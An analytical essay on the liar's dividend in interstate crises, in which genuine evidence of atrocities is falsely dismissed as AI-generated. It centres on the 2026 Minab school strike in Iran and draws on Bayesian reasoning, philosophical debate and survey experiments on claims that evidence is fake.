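# The liar's dividend in crises between states: how genuine evidence is dismissed as synthetic, and what could make it believed

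## What the liar's dividend is and who must be convinced in a crisis

In early March 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of small graves in the southern city of Minab. US strikes had hit a primary school there on 28 February and killed more than a hundred children. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called the picture AI-generated, but it was authentic, as Alimardani and Rigot recount in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026).

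The liar's dividend is the benefit that a person or government gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake when the public knows that convincing fakes exist. The American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) coined the term in *Deep Fakes*, a paper they put online in July 2018 and published in the California Law Review in 2019. They wrote about deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos that imitate real people or events and are made or substantially altered with AI.

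*Deep Fakes* is mostly about the harm that follows when people believe a fabrication, but its passage on the liar's dividend describes two ways the technology helps a liar deny a true accusation. He can forge counter-evidence, such as an altered video that seems to contradict the accusation, though Chesney and Citron thought this risky because somebody may expose the forgery. Or he can wait for the genuine recording to appear and call it a deepfake. They called the gain from this second, easier method the "liar's dividend" and observed that it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. Campaigns that teach people to distrust video therefore also help those whom a genuine video incriminates.

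The liar in the original idea was someone like a politician caught on tape and facing voters. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to war and adds that soldiers and civilians who have learned to suspect forged orders may ignore real ones, even if no one lies about them. The case of the graves at Minab differs from the original idea in another way. The accounts that disputed the photograph did not belong to the government that had bombed the school, so Washington may have benefited from the claim without having to make it.

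### Fakes, false denials, mistakes and false captions

Five days into the war, the European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* described false material circulating as real and real images circulating with a "false" label. People tend to call all of this "deepfakes", which obscures the differences between four kinds of case. The Minab strike produced an example of each.

People can pass off a fake as real. A widely shared image, which the British MP Zarah Sultana also posted, seemed to show parents leaning over body bags at the children's funeral. Siwei Lyu, a media forensics specialist, examined it for the fact-checking charity Full Fact and found the same face copied onto several shrouds. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact could find said it had shared the picture "symbolically", so the deception may have begun only when others passed it on. Such fakes can do real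 damage between states. In 2017, several Gulf governments began a confrontation with Qatar after hackers spread invented quotations from its emir. Byman and colleagues cite this episode, which required no AI.

In a false claim of fakery, the evidence is genuine and the speaker says that someone fabricated it, as in the attack on the graves photograph. The accused can also get much of the benefit by merely suggesting that evidence is fake, which is harder to refute than a definite statement. In July 2026, for example, a Fox News interviewer asked President Trump about images of what appeared to be fragments of American Tomahawk missiles at the school. He replied that it was "also possible that those images that you have are AI-generated", according to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”*.

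People also dismiss genuine evidence by honest mistake. A viral post said that footage of the wrecked school came from a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. DW's *Fact check* (2026), by the German broadcaster, found the footage genuine and noted that Grok, the chatbot on X, had made the same error. A month or so before the war, Poynter (2026), the American journalism institute, described reporters hesitating, with good reason, over a photograph Trump had posted of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in handcuffs. Outsiders cannot always tell a mistake from a lie, though. An Indian lawyer with a large following said in a post viewed more than 600,000 times that the Minab graves were in Indonesia and dated from the Covid pandemic. The fact-checking site Alt News showed that he was wrong, and had corrected him several times before, but his record of errors does not show whether he believed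 the claim.

Finally, a real photograph can carry a false description. On the day of the strike, an account on X posted a photograph of a missile and said it showed a misfired Iranian rocket hitting the school. The post got more than 1.4 million views. The missile was real, but the Thai public broadcaster, Thai PBS, found in *Images of alleged IRGC missile on Minab’s school* that the photograph showed snow-capped mountains and a dental clinic in Zanjan, more than 1,300 kilometres from Minab. Software that looks for signs of AI would not have exposed the false description, because the photograph was genuine.

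These categories can also be hard to separate. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians cheering at an aid site in Rafah run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a body with US and Israeli backing. Many viewers called it AI-generated, but the forensic expert Hany Farid found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the viewers had sound reasons to distrust the foundation but were wrong to doubt the footage itself. They say the footage was authentic and the deception was in presenting it as proof that the foundation was welcome. "Authentic" here means only that a camera or microphone recorded the event and that nobody deceptively altered the result, so authentic footage can still have a misleading caption.

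Many claims of fakery are true. In March 2022 a video appeared on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy seemed to tell his country to surrender. His office immediately and correctly disowned it. Honest and lying governments can both tell a listener abroad "that video is a fake", and any remedy for the liar's dividend has to leave honest governments able to say so.

### Who has to be convinced

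Political scientists generally define an interstate crisis as a confrontation in which a government sees a threat to something it values highly, has limited time to respond, and thinks that fighting has become more likely. Crises can also arise during a war, when a strike or a massacre threatens to widen it. The time limit makes false denials more useful than they would be in an ordinary scandal, because a government may have to decide before the evidence can be verified. Alimardani and Rigot observe that a lie need not survive verification, because an "interval of doubt" is enough.

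Evidence in a crisis has at least four audiences, and they differ greatly in what they can check for themselves.

When the evidence concerns a rival government's own conduct, that government often knows the truth already, because it has targeting records and can question its officers. AP (2026) reported that the US military had evidence about the Minab strike almost immediately, and Reuters' *Trump says 'nobody' attacked Iran girls' school 'on purpose'* (2026) noted that an initial internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. A photograph from Iran could add little to that. So asking what would "convince" an accused government usually means asking what would make it stop denying what happened, which depends on what everyone else believes.

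A government can't rely on its own knowledge when the evidence concerns another state, such as whether the troops across the border are really leaving or whether a leaked recording of the other side's president is real. It then needs satellites, intercepted messages and informants, and its officials may interpret them differently. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's "selective attention thesis" predicts that leaders and their intelligence services will find different indicators of an adversary's intentions credible. Evidence that convinces the analysts may therefore not convince their leader.

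Allies can ask for information the public never sees, such as the original file or the identity of the source, but the state that holds it decides whether to share it. A small ally without its own satellites may have little to check its partner's claims against, and an ally of any size may prefer not to examine those claims closely.

Third states and international bodies have even less access, though some of them have the power to condemn, impose sanctions or mediate. No independent agency had reached the site at Minab, according to Daily Sabah's *Probe points at US for airstrike on Iranian school that killed 165*. The UN Human Rights Council called for an impartial investigation and, according to Thai PBS, said that those responsible for the strike had a duty to investigate it and disclose the facts, which in practice meant asking the suspect for the evidence. Outsiders do have commercial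 satellite images and whatever witnesses post online. Samaneh Moafi, a researcher at the research group Forensic Architecture, told Democracy Now! that the group had used these to establish that the building had been a school for more than a decade.

The domestic public is the audience least able to check evidence. People in Minab saw the ruins, but nearly everyone else in Iran and the United States had to choose whom to trust, a choice that can go badly wrong. Alimardani and Rigot write that during the attacks of June 2025, part of Iran's population assumed the government was exaggerating or inventing civilian deaths until they saw the damage themselves. Decades of official lying had taught them to distrust it. Satellite images help the public less than they help specialists, since few people have practice in reading them, and a DW *Fact check* (2026) from late March found fake ones in circulation.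 Governments nonetheless watch domestic opinion closely in a crisis, partly because of audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down.

### Signals, indices and the photograph

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices, which helps explain what these audiences have lost. A signal is a statement or action by which one government tries to change what another believes, and which an insincere government could produce just as well. An ambassador's assurance that no attack is coming is a signal. An index is evidence that observers believe because they think the other side could not easily fake or control it. A fuel shortage at the front, or an order in a code the sender thinks is unbroken, can be an index of what an army will do.

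Whether evidence is an index depends on how hard the observer believes it is to fake. If the sender discovers that someone is reading its code, it can start planting messages, and once the observer suspects this, the intercepts become signals too.

For most of the twentieth century, photographs and recordings sat close to the index end. A camera records light from whatever is in front of it, so pictures were easy to take and hard to forge well. Retouchers removed disgraced officials from group portraits, and newspapers fell for staged scenes, but a convincing film of an event that never happened required actors, technicians, time and people who would keep quiet afterwards.

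Faking a recording has become much easier. Chesney and Citron describe a New York Times reporter who put his own face on a film actor's body. He used 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor, and needed an expert's help to make the result look realistic. By 2023 Byman and colleagues estimated that anyone with a reasonable background in machine learning could produce deepfake videos at scale on hardware costing perhaps $10,000 or less. In 2026 Alimardani and Rigot wrote that spreading the same doubt takes only a generative model and a social media account. A recording that anyone could have made without the event happening is now much more like an ambassador's assurance, which can be given whether or not it is true.

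The change probably matters less to rich governments than to everyone else, because they could always afford forgers and knew that their rivals could too. It also has almost no effect on satellite pictures, which remain an index for the government whose own satellite took them. When that government gives the pictures to other states, however, those states receive a signal from an interested party. The United States faced the same problem in 1962 when it showed other states its photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba.

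### Signatures and provenance

Engineers have tried to restore some of the difficulty of faking by adding safeguards to the file itself. Their basic tool is the hash, a short code, often 64 characters long, that a computer calculates from a file. If someone brightens a face or changes a single pixel, the code no longer matches, as Poynter explains. To create a digital signature, the signer's device combines the hash with a secret key to produce a second code. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Forging a valid signature without the secret key is meant to be infeasible.

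A signature cannot prove that the scene was not staged, that the caption is true or that the signer is honest. To judge those things, people look at provenance, the documented history of a piece of evidence from its capture to its current viewer. Knowing only the last step of that history offers little protection. DW reported that the German magazine Der Spiegel and the broadcaster RTL received AI-manipulated pictures of Iran from reputable news agencies. Those agencies got them from Abaca Press, a French agency, which got them from SalamPix, an Iranian one.

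The provenance of the Minab graves photograph was easy to find but did not settle much. Alt News traced it to Araghchi's own post and to a Reuters page that credited Iranian sources, so it came from a country at war with the United States. A valid signature from the Iranian foreign ministry would have shown a sceptic in Washington only that the ministry had released the picture, which nobody disputed. Alt News gave outsiders better grounds for belief when it compared an image of the burial site with Google Maps and placed it at Minab's cemetery.

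### Denial before AI

Deniers exploited distrust of the source long before AI could generate photographs. In April 1943 Germany announced that it had found mass graves of Polish officers in the Katyn forest, near Smolensk. The Soviet security police had shot them in 1940. Moscow called the German account a fabrication, blamed the Germans for the killings, and broke off relations with the Polish government in exile, which had asked the Red Cross to investigate. The Red Cross never did, because it would not act without Soviet consent. The Soviet denial was plausible because the evidence came from Nazi Germany, which lied constantly and wanted to divide the Allies. Britain's ambassador to the Polish government in exile privately concluded that the Soviets were probably guilty, but the British government kept his report secret. Moscow admitted responsibility in 1990.

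So this kind of denial existed before fabrication became easy, though it now seems to take less effort. Moscow had to supply a rival story about Katyn, with a different killer and a different date, and in 1944 it convened a commission to support it. Someone who dismisses evidence as AI-generated doesn't need a rival story. In the Fox News interview, Trump offered no alternative account of the fragments, and *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him as doubting that anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

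Private citizens can now help to discredit evidence of atrocities. Only a state could have cut communications as the Ethiopian government did during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022, probably to hide atrocities. But a private citizen can post a fake that deniers then cite as a reason to doubt genuine evidence. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and presented it as a record of the Iranian government's killing of protesters that January. Alimardani and Rigot argue that when fact-checkers exposed the image, they helped the government to treat all evidence of the killings as suspect, though Alimardani and Rigot do not measure how many people this persuaded.

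A sceptic could reply that most people who accepted Moscow's story in 1943 wanted to believe it, that the same is true of people who now dismiss evidence as "AI", and that the word has merely replaced "propaganda". Alimardani and Rigot partly agree, since they see AI as supplying new language for an old practice. Experiments can test whether the new language persuades anyone whom the old would not have.

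## Why a false claim of fakery can succeed: the reasoning and the experiments

Footage of an air strike persuades people because it probably would not exist without a strike. A false claim of fakery can make people doubt this, and simple arithmetic shows how much that doubt can weaken the footage as evidence.

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, the ratio works as a multiplier:

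posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds an observer gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterwards.

Suppose an official in a neutral country thinks there is an even chance that a government bombed a village, so her prior odds are 1 to 1. Then a video that seems to show the bombing appears online. She thinks such footage had a 0.6 chance of appearing if the strike happened, since somebody would probably have filmed it. If there was no strike, she puts the chance at 0.01, because a forger would have needed money, skill and discreet accomplices. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.01, or 60, which raises her odds to 60 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

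Now suppose that anyone can fabricate such footage in an afternoon, so she raises her estimate of the probability that the video would exist without a strike from 0.01 to 0.2. The video's likelihood ratio is then only 3, which leaves her at 3 to 1, or 75%, that the strike happened. Her confidence has fallen only because she changed that estimate, since nobody has tampered with the video or shown her a fake of this strike.

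How much this matters depends on how likely the observer already thought the strike was. The table repeats the calculation for one observer who thought it likely and another who thought it unlikely. Its last column adds a satellite image with a likelihood ratio of 20.

| Starting odds that the strike happened | After the video, if fakes are hard to make | After the video, if fakes are cheap | After the video and the satellite image, if fakes are cheap |
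|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 (91%) | 600 to 1 (99.8%) | 30 to 1 (97%) | 600 to 1 (99.8%) |
| 1 to 1 (50%) | 60 to 1 (98%) | 3 to 1 (75%) | 60 to 1 (98%) |
| 1 to 10 (9%) | 6 to 1 (86%) | 3 to 10 (23%) | 6 to 1 (86%) |

The accused government's allies, and much of its own public, probably start near the bottom row. A video could convince even them when fakes were hard to make. Once fakes are easy to make, they can watch the same video and still reasonably conclude that the strike probably never happened. The change makes little difference to people who already expected the worst of the government.

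### Independent corroboration

The satellite image in the last column shows new craters in the village. The official thinks such an image is twenty times as likely if the strike happened as if it didn't. Multiplying her odds of 3 to 1 by 20 brings them back to 60 to 1. The image makes up for the weakness of the video, though the video itself is no stronger as evidence than before.

She may multiply the two ratios only if the sources are independent, meaning that if there was no strike, a fake video would not make a misleading satellite image more likely. A second clip from the same anonymous account is not independent, because whoever forged one could easily forge another. A hundred reposts of the first clip add no evidence. An image from a commercial operator whose satellite happened to pass overhead is much more independent, provided that she gets it from the operator and not from a screenshot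 on social media.

Some legal systems have long required corroboration. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) cites the rule in Scots criminal law that one witness cannot prove a crucial fact without support from a second, independent source.

The second source must also be relevant to the same question. Craters confirm that something exploded, but they may not show whose aircraft dropped the bomb, so a government that stops denying the explosion can still deny responsibility.

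Measured ratios can mislead in the same way. Forensic voice examiners calculate how much better a recording fits the named speaker than it fits somebody else. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) reports ratios between 3.1 and 388 for four genuine recordings. Full clones made with YourTTS all scored below 1, which counts against the voice being the named speaker's. But of four recordings cloned entirely with the commercial service ElevenLabs, two scored 32.7 and 14.9, well within the genuine range, and the examiners flagged neither as synthetic. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates that a ratio of 33 in favour of the general's voice over another man's may be very weak evidence that the general rather than a machine produced the recording.

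### What a denial adds

The official can treat a denial as evidence in the same way. Suppose that guilty governments deny such strikes 95% of the time and innocent ones 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the denial is 0.95 divided by 0.99, or about 0.96, so her odds fall from 60 to 1 to about 58 to 1. She learns almost nothing from the denial because she expected one whether or not the government was guilty.

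So a bare denial has to work indirectly, by raising her estimate of how likely the footage was to appear without a strike. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, once dismissed a report by Amnesty International by saying "You can forge anything these days". That is no reason to think anyone forged this particular evidence, but a listener may raise her estimate after hearing it. If she raises it from 0.01 to 0.2, her odds that the strike happened fall by a factor of twenty, whereas the denial by itself reduced them by 4%.

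A careful listener would resist, because the estimate depends on more than what software can do. The 0.2 is the chance that somebody would have made and circulated such footage if there had been no strike, which requires a forger with a motive. A denier can name an enemy as that forger. The accusation is more plausible between states at war than between most politicians at home, because a state at war often has good reason to invent an atrocity.

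An honest government's denial, "that video is a fake", also has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if the listener thinks a guilty government would have said the same. But suppose the official believed that a government with a record of owning up would admit a real strike half the time. Its denial would then have a ratio of about 0.5. When fakes are easy to make, that would lower her odds that the strike was real from 3 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Past candour therefore makes a later denial more credible, and this matters most when recordings are weak evidence.

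A claim of fakery can also help whoever makes it without making anyone doubt the evidence. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that such a claim may delay proceedings at the International Criminal Court or force the parties into costly disputes between experts, even if it never persuades the judges.

### The dividend as a formula

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, wrote the liar's dividend down as a calculation of this kind. They imagine a voter looking at a political recording that has passed a detector, which is software that estimates whether a file is synthetic. Leaving aside digital signatures, which their full equation also covers, their result in odds form is:

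odds that the recording is genuine = (1 − π) / π × (1 − f) / (1 − s)

Here π is the share of circulating political recordings that are synthetic, s is the share of synthetic recordings the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine ones it wrongly flags. The first fraction is the prior odds and the second is the likelihood ratio of a "pass". The liar's dividend is the probability that a recording is synthetic after it passes, because this is the doubt a politician can exploit when a genuine recording incriminates them.

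Suppose a detector catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If one recording in ten is synthetic, the voter can be 97% confident that a recording the detector doesn't flag is genuine. If three in ten are synthetic, her confidence falls to 88%. The dividend grows from 3% to 12%, but this fall in confidence is much less alarming than the drop from 98% to 75% in the hypothetical air strike.

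Part of the reason is that π is the average share of fakes across all political recordings, most of which nobody has much reason to forge. In a crisis, the dispute is about one recording that would badly damage one side, and fakes may be far more common among such recordings. The formula also uses the true share of fakes, whereas a denier tries to influence how large people believe that share is.

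Darapaneni and colleagues themselves doubt that voters reason this way. They cite research in which fabricated news changed few minds, and they suggest that the larger harm is that people feel "licensed to disbelieve the genuine". If so, a denial might help a politician without convincing many people that the recording is fake. The experiments described below give this some support.

### Fallis and his critics

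The philosopher Don Fallis describes the harm as a loss of information. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) draws on an account by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which a signal carries information about an event to the extent that receiving it changes the event's probability. Skyrms measures that information as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. In the invented example, the video used to raise the probability the official gave the strike from 50% to 98%, and now raises it only to 75%. The video's information about the strike has therefore fallen from 0.97 bits to 0.58.

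Fallis argues that videos carried so much information because they were hard to fake, according to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019). In *Seeing is not believing*, he adds that people lack the time to verify everything and need some sources they can trust, and that video is often the next best thing to being there.

On this view, people lose something even if they never see a fake. Harris, in *Real Fakes*, adds that fakes can deprive people of knowledge even if they keep their true beliefs, because they no longer have adequate grounds for those beliefs. For example, a foreign ministry might correctly believe that a neighbour had bombed a village but be unable to justify sanctions to a sceptical parliament.

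Regina Rini, also a philosopher, thinks the change is one of kind and not only of degree. Recordings used to provide a check on what people say. They could expose a particular lie, and speakers were more honest in general because they knew a tape might exist. But if viewers have to trust whoever made the recording, it becomes another piece of testimony and is no longer an independent check.

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote answers both of them. He agrees with Fallis that deepfakes make recordings somewhat less reliable, but rejects the idea that the camera alone ever made them trustworthy. People could rely on news photographs because photographers and editors punished faking, so viewers depended on the profession's habits rather than any one person's word.

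His best evidence is historical. In 1871 the portraitist Eugène Appert photographed actors, pasted the heads of Paris Communards onto their bodies and sold the results as pictures of the Commune's crimes. Film-makers used toy boats to recreate naval battles of the Spanish-American War of 1898. By the 1880s American newspapers routinely altered their pictures. Over the following decades press photographers gained the public's trust by committing themselves to factual pictures and making "faker" a professional insult, even though no invention had made faking harder.

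Part of his case is out of date, because he wrote in 2022, when he could call most deepfakes "superbly janky". That no longer describes the best ones. But his argument about sources does not depend on deepfakes being bad. If a respected news agency would fire anyone who submitted a fake, the chance of it publishing footage of an imaginary strike may stay close to 0.01 however easy fakes become to make.

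I̶t is much weaker in a war between states.

Footage often comes from one of the warring sides or from an anonymous phone, and the two sides share no profession that could punish a forger. Respected news agencies help only if they notice the fakes, and in 2026 some passed AI-manipulated pictures of Iran on to German newsrooms. An agency's standards also won't persuade people who think it speaks for the enemy. In 1898, toy boats on film passed for warships partly because few viewers could check what had happened off Cuba or the Philippines.

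*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) offers a different reason not to be alarmed, based on the study of animal signals. Animals keep responding to signals that mimics sometimes exploit, as long as responding benefits them on average. Deepfakes may likewise lead viewers to accept more false recordings while the overall threat remains negligible. This is plausible for everyday viewing, where mistakes are frequent but do little harm. It is less reassuring when a government is deciding whether to retaliate for an attack, because one mistake could start a war.

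### The American experiments

If a claim of fakery works by making fabrication seem likely, it should lower people's belief in the evidence and do better than an old-fashioned denial. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested both predictions in five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Of the participants, 11,820 read about a political scandal and 3,467 watched it on video.

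The studies used real scandals in which four former politicians, two from each party, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. After seeing one of these scandals, participants in four of the studies saw either no response from the politician or a claim of misinformation that the researchers had written. One version of the claim relied on "informational uncertainty", the idea that nobody can tell what is true any more. The researchers modelled it partly on Assad's remark about forgery and partly on a Spanish foreign minister's attempt to discredit photographs of police violence in Catalonia. The other version, "oppositional rallying", blamed the politician's opponents and appealed to supporters to unite behind the politician.

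Both versions worked against written reports. Participants rated how far they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. Across the studies, the appeal to uncertainty raised the combined score for these ratings by 0.17 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first study, 44% of participants who read about the scandal but saw no response said they would not support the politician. A claim of misinformation cut that to between 32% and 34%. The attack on opponents raised support in both parties, by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and 0.17 in the rival party.

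The claims mostly failed against video. The researchers tested each of two versions in two studies, and only one of the four comparisons showed a significant gain. In November 2022, the attack on opponents produced a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, whereas the same attack had no significant effect in February 2021. Schiff and colleagues suggest the results differed because more people had heard of deepfakes by the later study (92%, up from 78%), or because partisan feeling was running high just after the midterm elections, but the two samples also came from different survey companies.

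The gap between text and video is also hard to interpret because the denials differed. Politicians in the text condition called a story false, while those in the video condition said that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bolder claim. The strongest results in these experiments therefore concern denials of written reports, not false claims that recordings were faked.

In one study, again using written scandals, researchers compared the appeal to uncertainty with a plain denial and with an apology. The appeal to uncertainty beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be chance. This result bears on the sceptic's suspicion that "AI" has merely replaced "propaganda" as the word for unwelcome evidence. The researchers acknowledge that today's dividend may be no larger than the one liars always enjoyed, although it is also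 possible that widespread distrust now helps plain denials too. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to think that talk of misinformation persuades many people whom a plain denial would not.

The results on belief are mixed as well. The early studies found no significant effect on whether people believed the scandal. Participants in the last study answered a more precise question, whether the politician "really said" the words. When the politician did not respond, 44% thought so, compared with 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and 35% after the attack on opponents. That fits the Bayesian account, but support rose even in studies where measured belief did not fall. Some participants may have admired a politician who hit back, or welcomed an excuse to stay loyal.

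In the second study, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by a barely significant 0.08 standard deviations, and the gain disappeared when participants immediately read a fact-check rejecting the claim. In a real dispute, people may wait days or weeks for such a correction, or never see it.

### A dividend against video

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel thought it too early to conclude that video was safe from false claims of fakery. They ran an experiment in early 2024 and published it in 2026. The 182 German-speaking participants, mostly students, each watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring words in a speech. They imagined finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk, then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

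The politicians who claimed the evidence was a deepfake scored about 4.2 on a seven-point scale of leadership ability, while those who apologised scored about 3.0. The estimated effect was 1.22 points, or roughly one standard deviation. This is about ten times the advantage over an apology that Schiff and colleagues had found for written scandals.

Much of this gap may come from the apology, because a politician who apologises for being drunk at work confirms that he was. Participants also rated how decisive and capable of strong leadership he seemed, and an apology might undermine both qualities. Without a group that saw no response, nobody can tell how much the deepfake claim raised the scores and how much the apology lowered them. Grohmann and colleagues recommend adding such a group in future work.

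The same problem affects their finding on belief. Participants who read the deepfake claim were more inclined to think the video was manipulated, by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. But the other group read an apology confirming that the video was real, which may have made them less suspicious. Even if the claim did raise suspicion by that much, thinking the video was fake accounted for only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point preference for the denier, so most of that preference had some other cause.

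One detail suggests that video had already lost some authority by 2024. Viewers of one of the two clips rated it 4.09 for manipulation on average, close to "undecided", even after reading an apology in which the politician confirmed it was real. This may partly be because the researchers had just given them a definition of deepfakes, and because slurred speech looks a little like a doctored clip.

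### Reactions in Sudan

Experiments test claims of fakery on people who have little at stake, but Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied how people responded to such claims during Sudan's civil war. The war between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, began in April 2023.

In July 2023, after a recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol talking with two other men was leaked, he posted that AI had generated it. The recording was authentic. Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments under the post and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of Ardol's claim and 1.9% accepted it. The most common reason for distrust was that AI could not have produced such a recording. One commenter pointed to a moment when two voices overlapped while a satellite navigation device was audible in the background. Others said that Ardol was a known liar, or too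 unimportant for anyone to bother faking.

This typical false claim of fakery clearly failed, which fits the Bayesian account well. Commenters thought that fabrication was difficult and that nobody had a motive for it, so a bare denial from a distrusted man did little to change their minds. Their main reason was the difficulty of fabrication, which no longer holds. Voice cloning has improved so much since 2023 that overlapping speech and background noise don't prove a recording is genuine.

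People were much more doubtful about videos of Hemedti, the commander of the Rapid Support Forces. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that he was dead and that AI had generated every later sign that he was alive. Mohamed cites a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, in which 47.4% of the 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing the rumour disbelieved the video or were unsure about it. Many Sudanese had reason to want him dead, and some hoped that his death would end the war, whereas few people had anything to gain from believing Ardol.

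Commenters responded similarly to actual fakes. When a news presenter posted AI-generated audio in which the army's leader appeared to order attacks on civilians, 82.1% of the comments Mohamed sampled expressed distrust. Only about a tenth of the reasons she recorded concerned AI, while more than a third concerned the presenter's credibility. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended what the general seemed to say. Those who distrusted the post were right, but a forger who told them what they wanted to hear might have fooled them more easily.

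Mohamed acknowledges that comments can prove little. People who comment are probably more political than those who only read, and X's algorithm selected the posts they saw. She excluded comments containing profanity and counted doubts about the surrounding story, as well as doubts about the recording, as "distrust". The 91.4% figure therefore comes from popular replies to one unpopular man and does not estimate the share of Sudanese who would see through a false denial.

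### From scandals to crises between states

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary citizens, so it is most useful for judging what a government can gain with its own public. It is much weaker evidence about a rival government, which has its own satellites and intercepts. Unlike people filling in an online survey, that government's analysts may disbelieve a denial because of a source they cannot reveal. The German experiment comes closest to testing the public in a third country, since its participants could not vote for the American politicians and mostly did not know them. They still preferred a politician who denied the accusation to one who expressed remorse, so partisan loyalty cannot be the whole explanation.

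How well a claim of fakery works also depends on the alternative it is compared with. A government accused during a crisis usually chooses between silence, a plain denial and calling the evidence fake, and rarely considers an immediate apology. The American studies suggest that a claim of misinformation works better than silence but may not work better than a plain denial. Governments could still prefer to blame AI because they then don't have to give their own account of what happened.

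The weak results against video may also be out of date. They come from 2021 and 2022, before most people had seen a convincing AI-generated film, and familiarity with such films should make the next denial more plausible. But a government fighting a long war may have to make dozens of these denials, and Grohmann and colleagues note that nobody knows whether repeated claims of fakery keep working or eventually destroy the speaker's credibility.

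Wartime evidence also tends to be weaker than the videos in these experiments, which showed a recognisable person speaking to a camera. A picture of a crater or a row of graves cannot show who was responsible, so viewers need a caption, an expert or a reporter to tell them. Many other people learn of the footage only from a written account. These audiences are more like the participants who read about a scandal, among whom denials worked well.

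The scandals were also trivial compared with a massacre. A higher death toll could make people less willing to forgive a denial, or it could make the truth about their own side harder to accept. The experiments cannot show which, because the researchers deliberately chose embarrassing remarks by politicians who had left office. The results are still a reason not to judge a wartime denial only by how many people believe it. In the American studies, support for the politician rose more consistently than belief in the scandal fell, and a leader who wants to continue a bombing campaign needs the public to support him more than he needs them to agree about what a video shows.

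## Denied evidence of civilian deaths in Iran, Gaza and Sudan

Denials of atrocities in recent wars have tended to follow the same sequence. An attack kills civilians, and a few witnesses record fragments of it, often in danger or during a communications blackout. The recordings spread online without information about their origin, and someone calls them fake. Investigators verify them days or months later, but some people still doubt them. The school strike at Minab went through every stage, and several organisations have documented it in detail.

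### The strike at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, one of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of it. Human Rights Watch (2026) examined about forty satellite images covering 25 years and found that a wall had separated the school from the compound since 2016. By August 2017 the courtyard had the markings of a football pitch.

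On the morning of 28 February, as the war began, school staff were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. The building was still intact in a satellite image taken at 10:23. An injured teacher said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war. The first video of the attack was online by 11:47.

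Bystanders filmed black smoke, a partly collapsed roof and people screaming outside. Independent evidence then became scarce. Iran's authorities shut down the internet the same day, and traffic fell by 98%. AP found that families were afraid to speak out and that the authorities were reportedly detaining people who tried to contact foreign media. Human Rights Watch could not safely interview witnesses, so it spoke to two people who had interviewed them.

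The Iranian government therefore became the main supplier of pictures. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) points out that state media document civilian deaths from foreign strikes. The same authentic pictures serve as propaganda, which gives people a reason to dismiss them. A Minab resident told AP that all the victims' parents had to attend the mass funeral shown on state television, but the deaths were real even if the government had arranged the crowd.

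### The photograph of the graves

On 2 March Araghchi posted his photograph of the graves, with a caption saying they were for "more than 160 innocent young girls". Many people saw it only in reposts. Platforms often strip a file's origin data on upload, as Alimardani and Rigot complain, so viewers had little except the caption to judge it by.

AI-generated pictures of the funeral were spreading at the same time, including one that Lead Stories examined in *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral* (2026). Someone who had just learned that one of these pictures was synthetic might easily suspect the genuine photograph too.

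Neither of the groups that disputed the photograph needed prompting from Washington. Alimardani and Rigot mention no officials among those who called it AI-generated, only opposition accounts abroad. These exiles had reason to distrust an Iranian minister, because his government's forces had killed large numbers of protesters weeks earlier. The claim that the graves were in Indonesia came from a lawyer who supports India's ruling party, the BJP. Alt News found that he was replying to a spokesperson for the rival Congress party.

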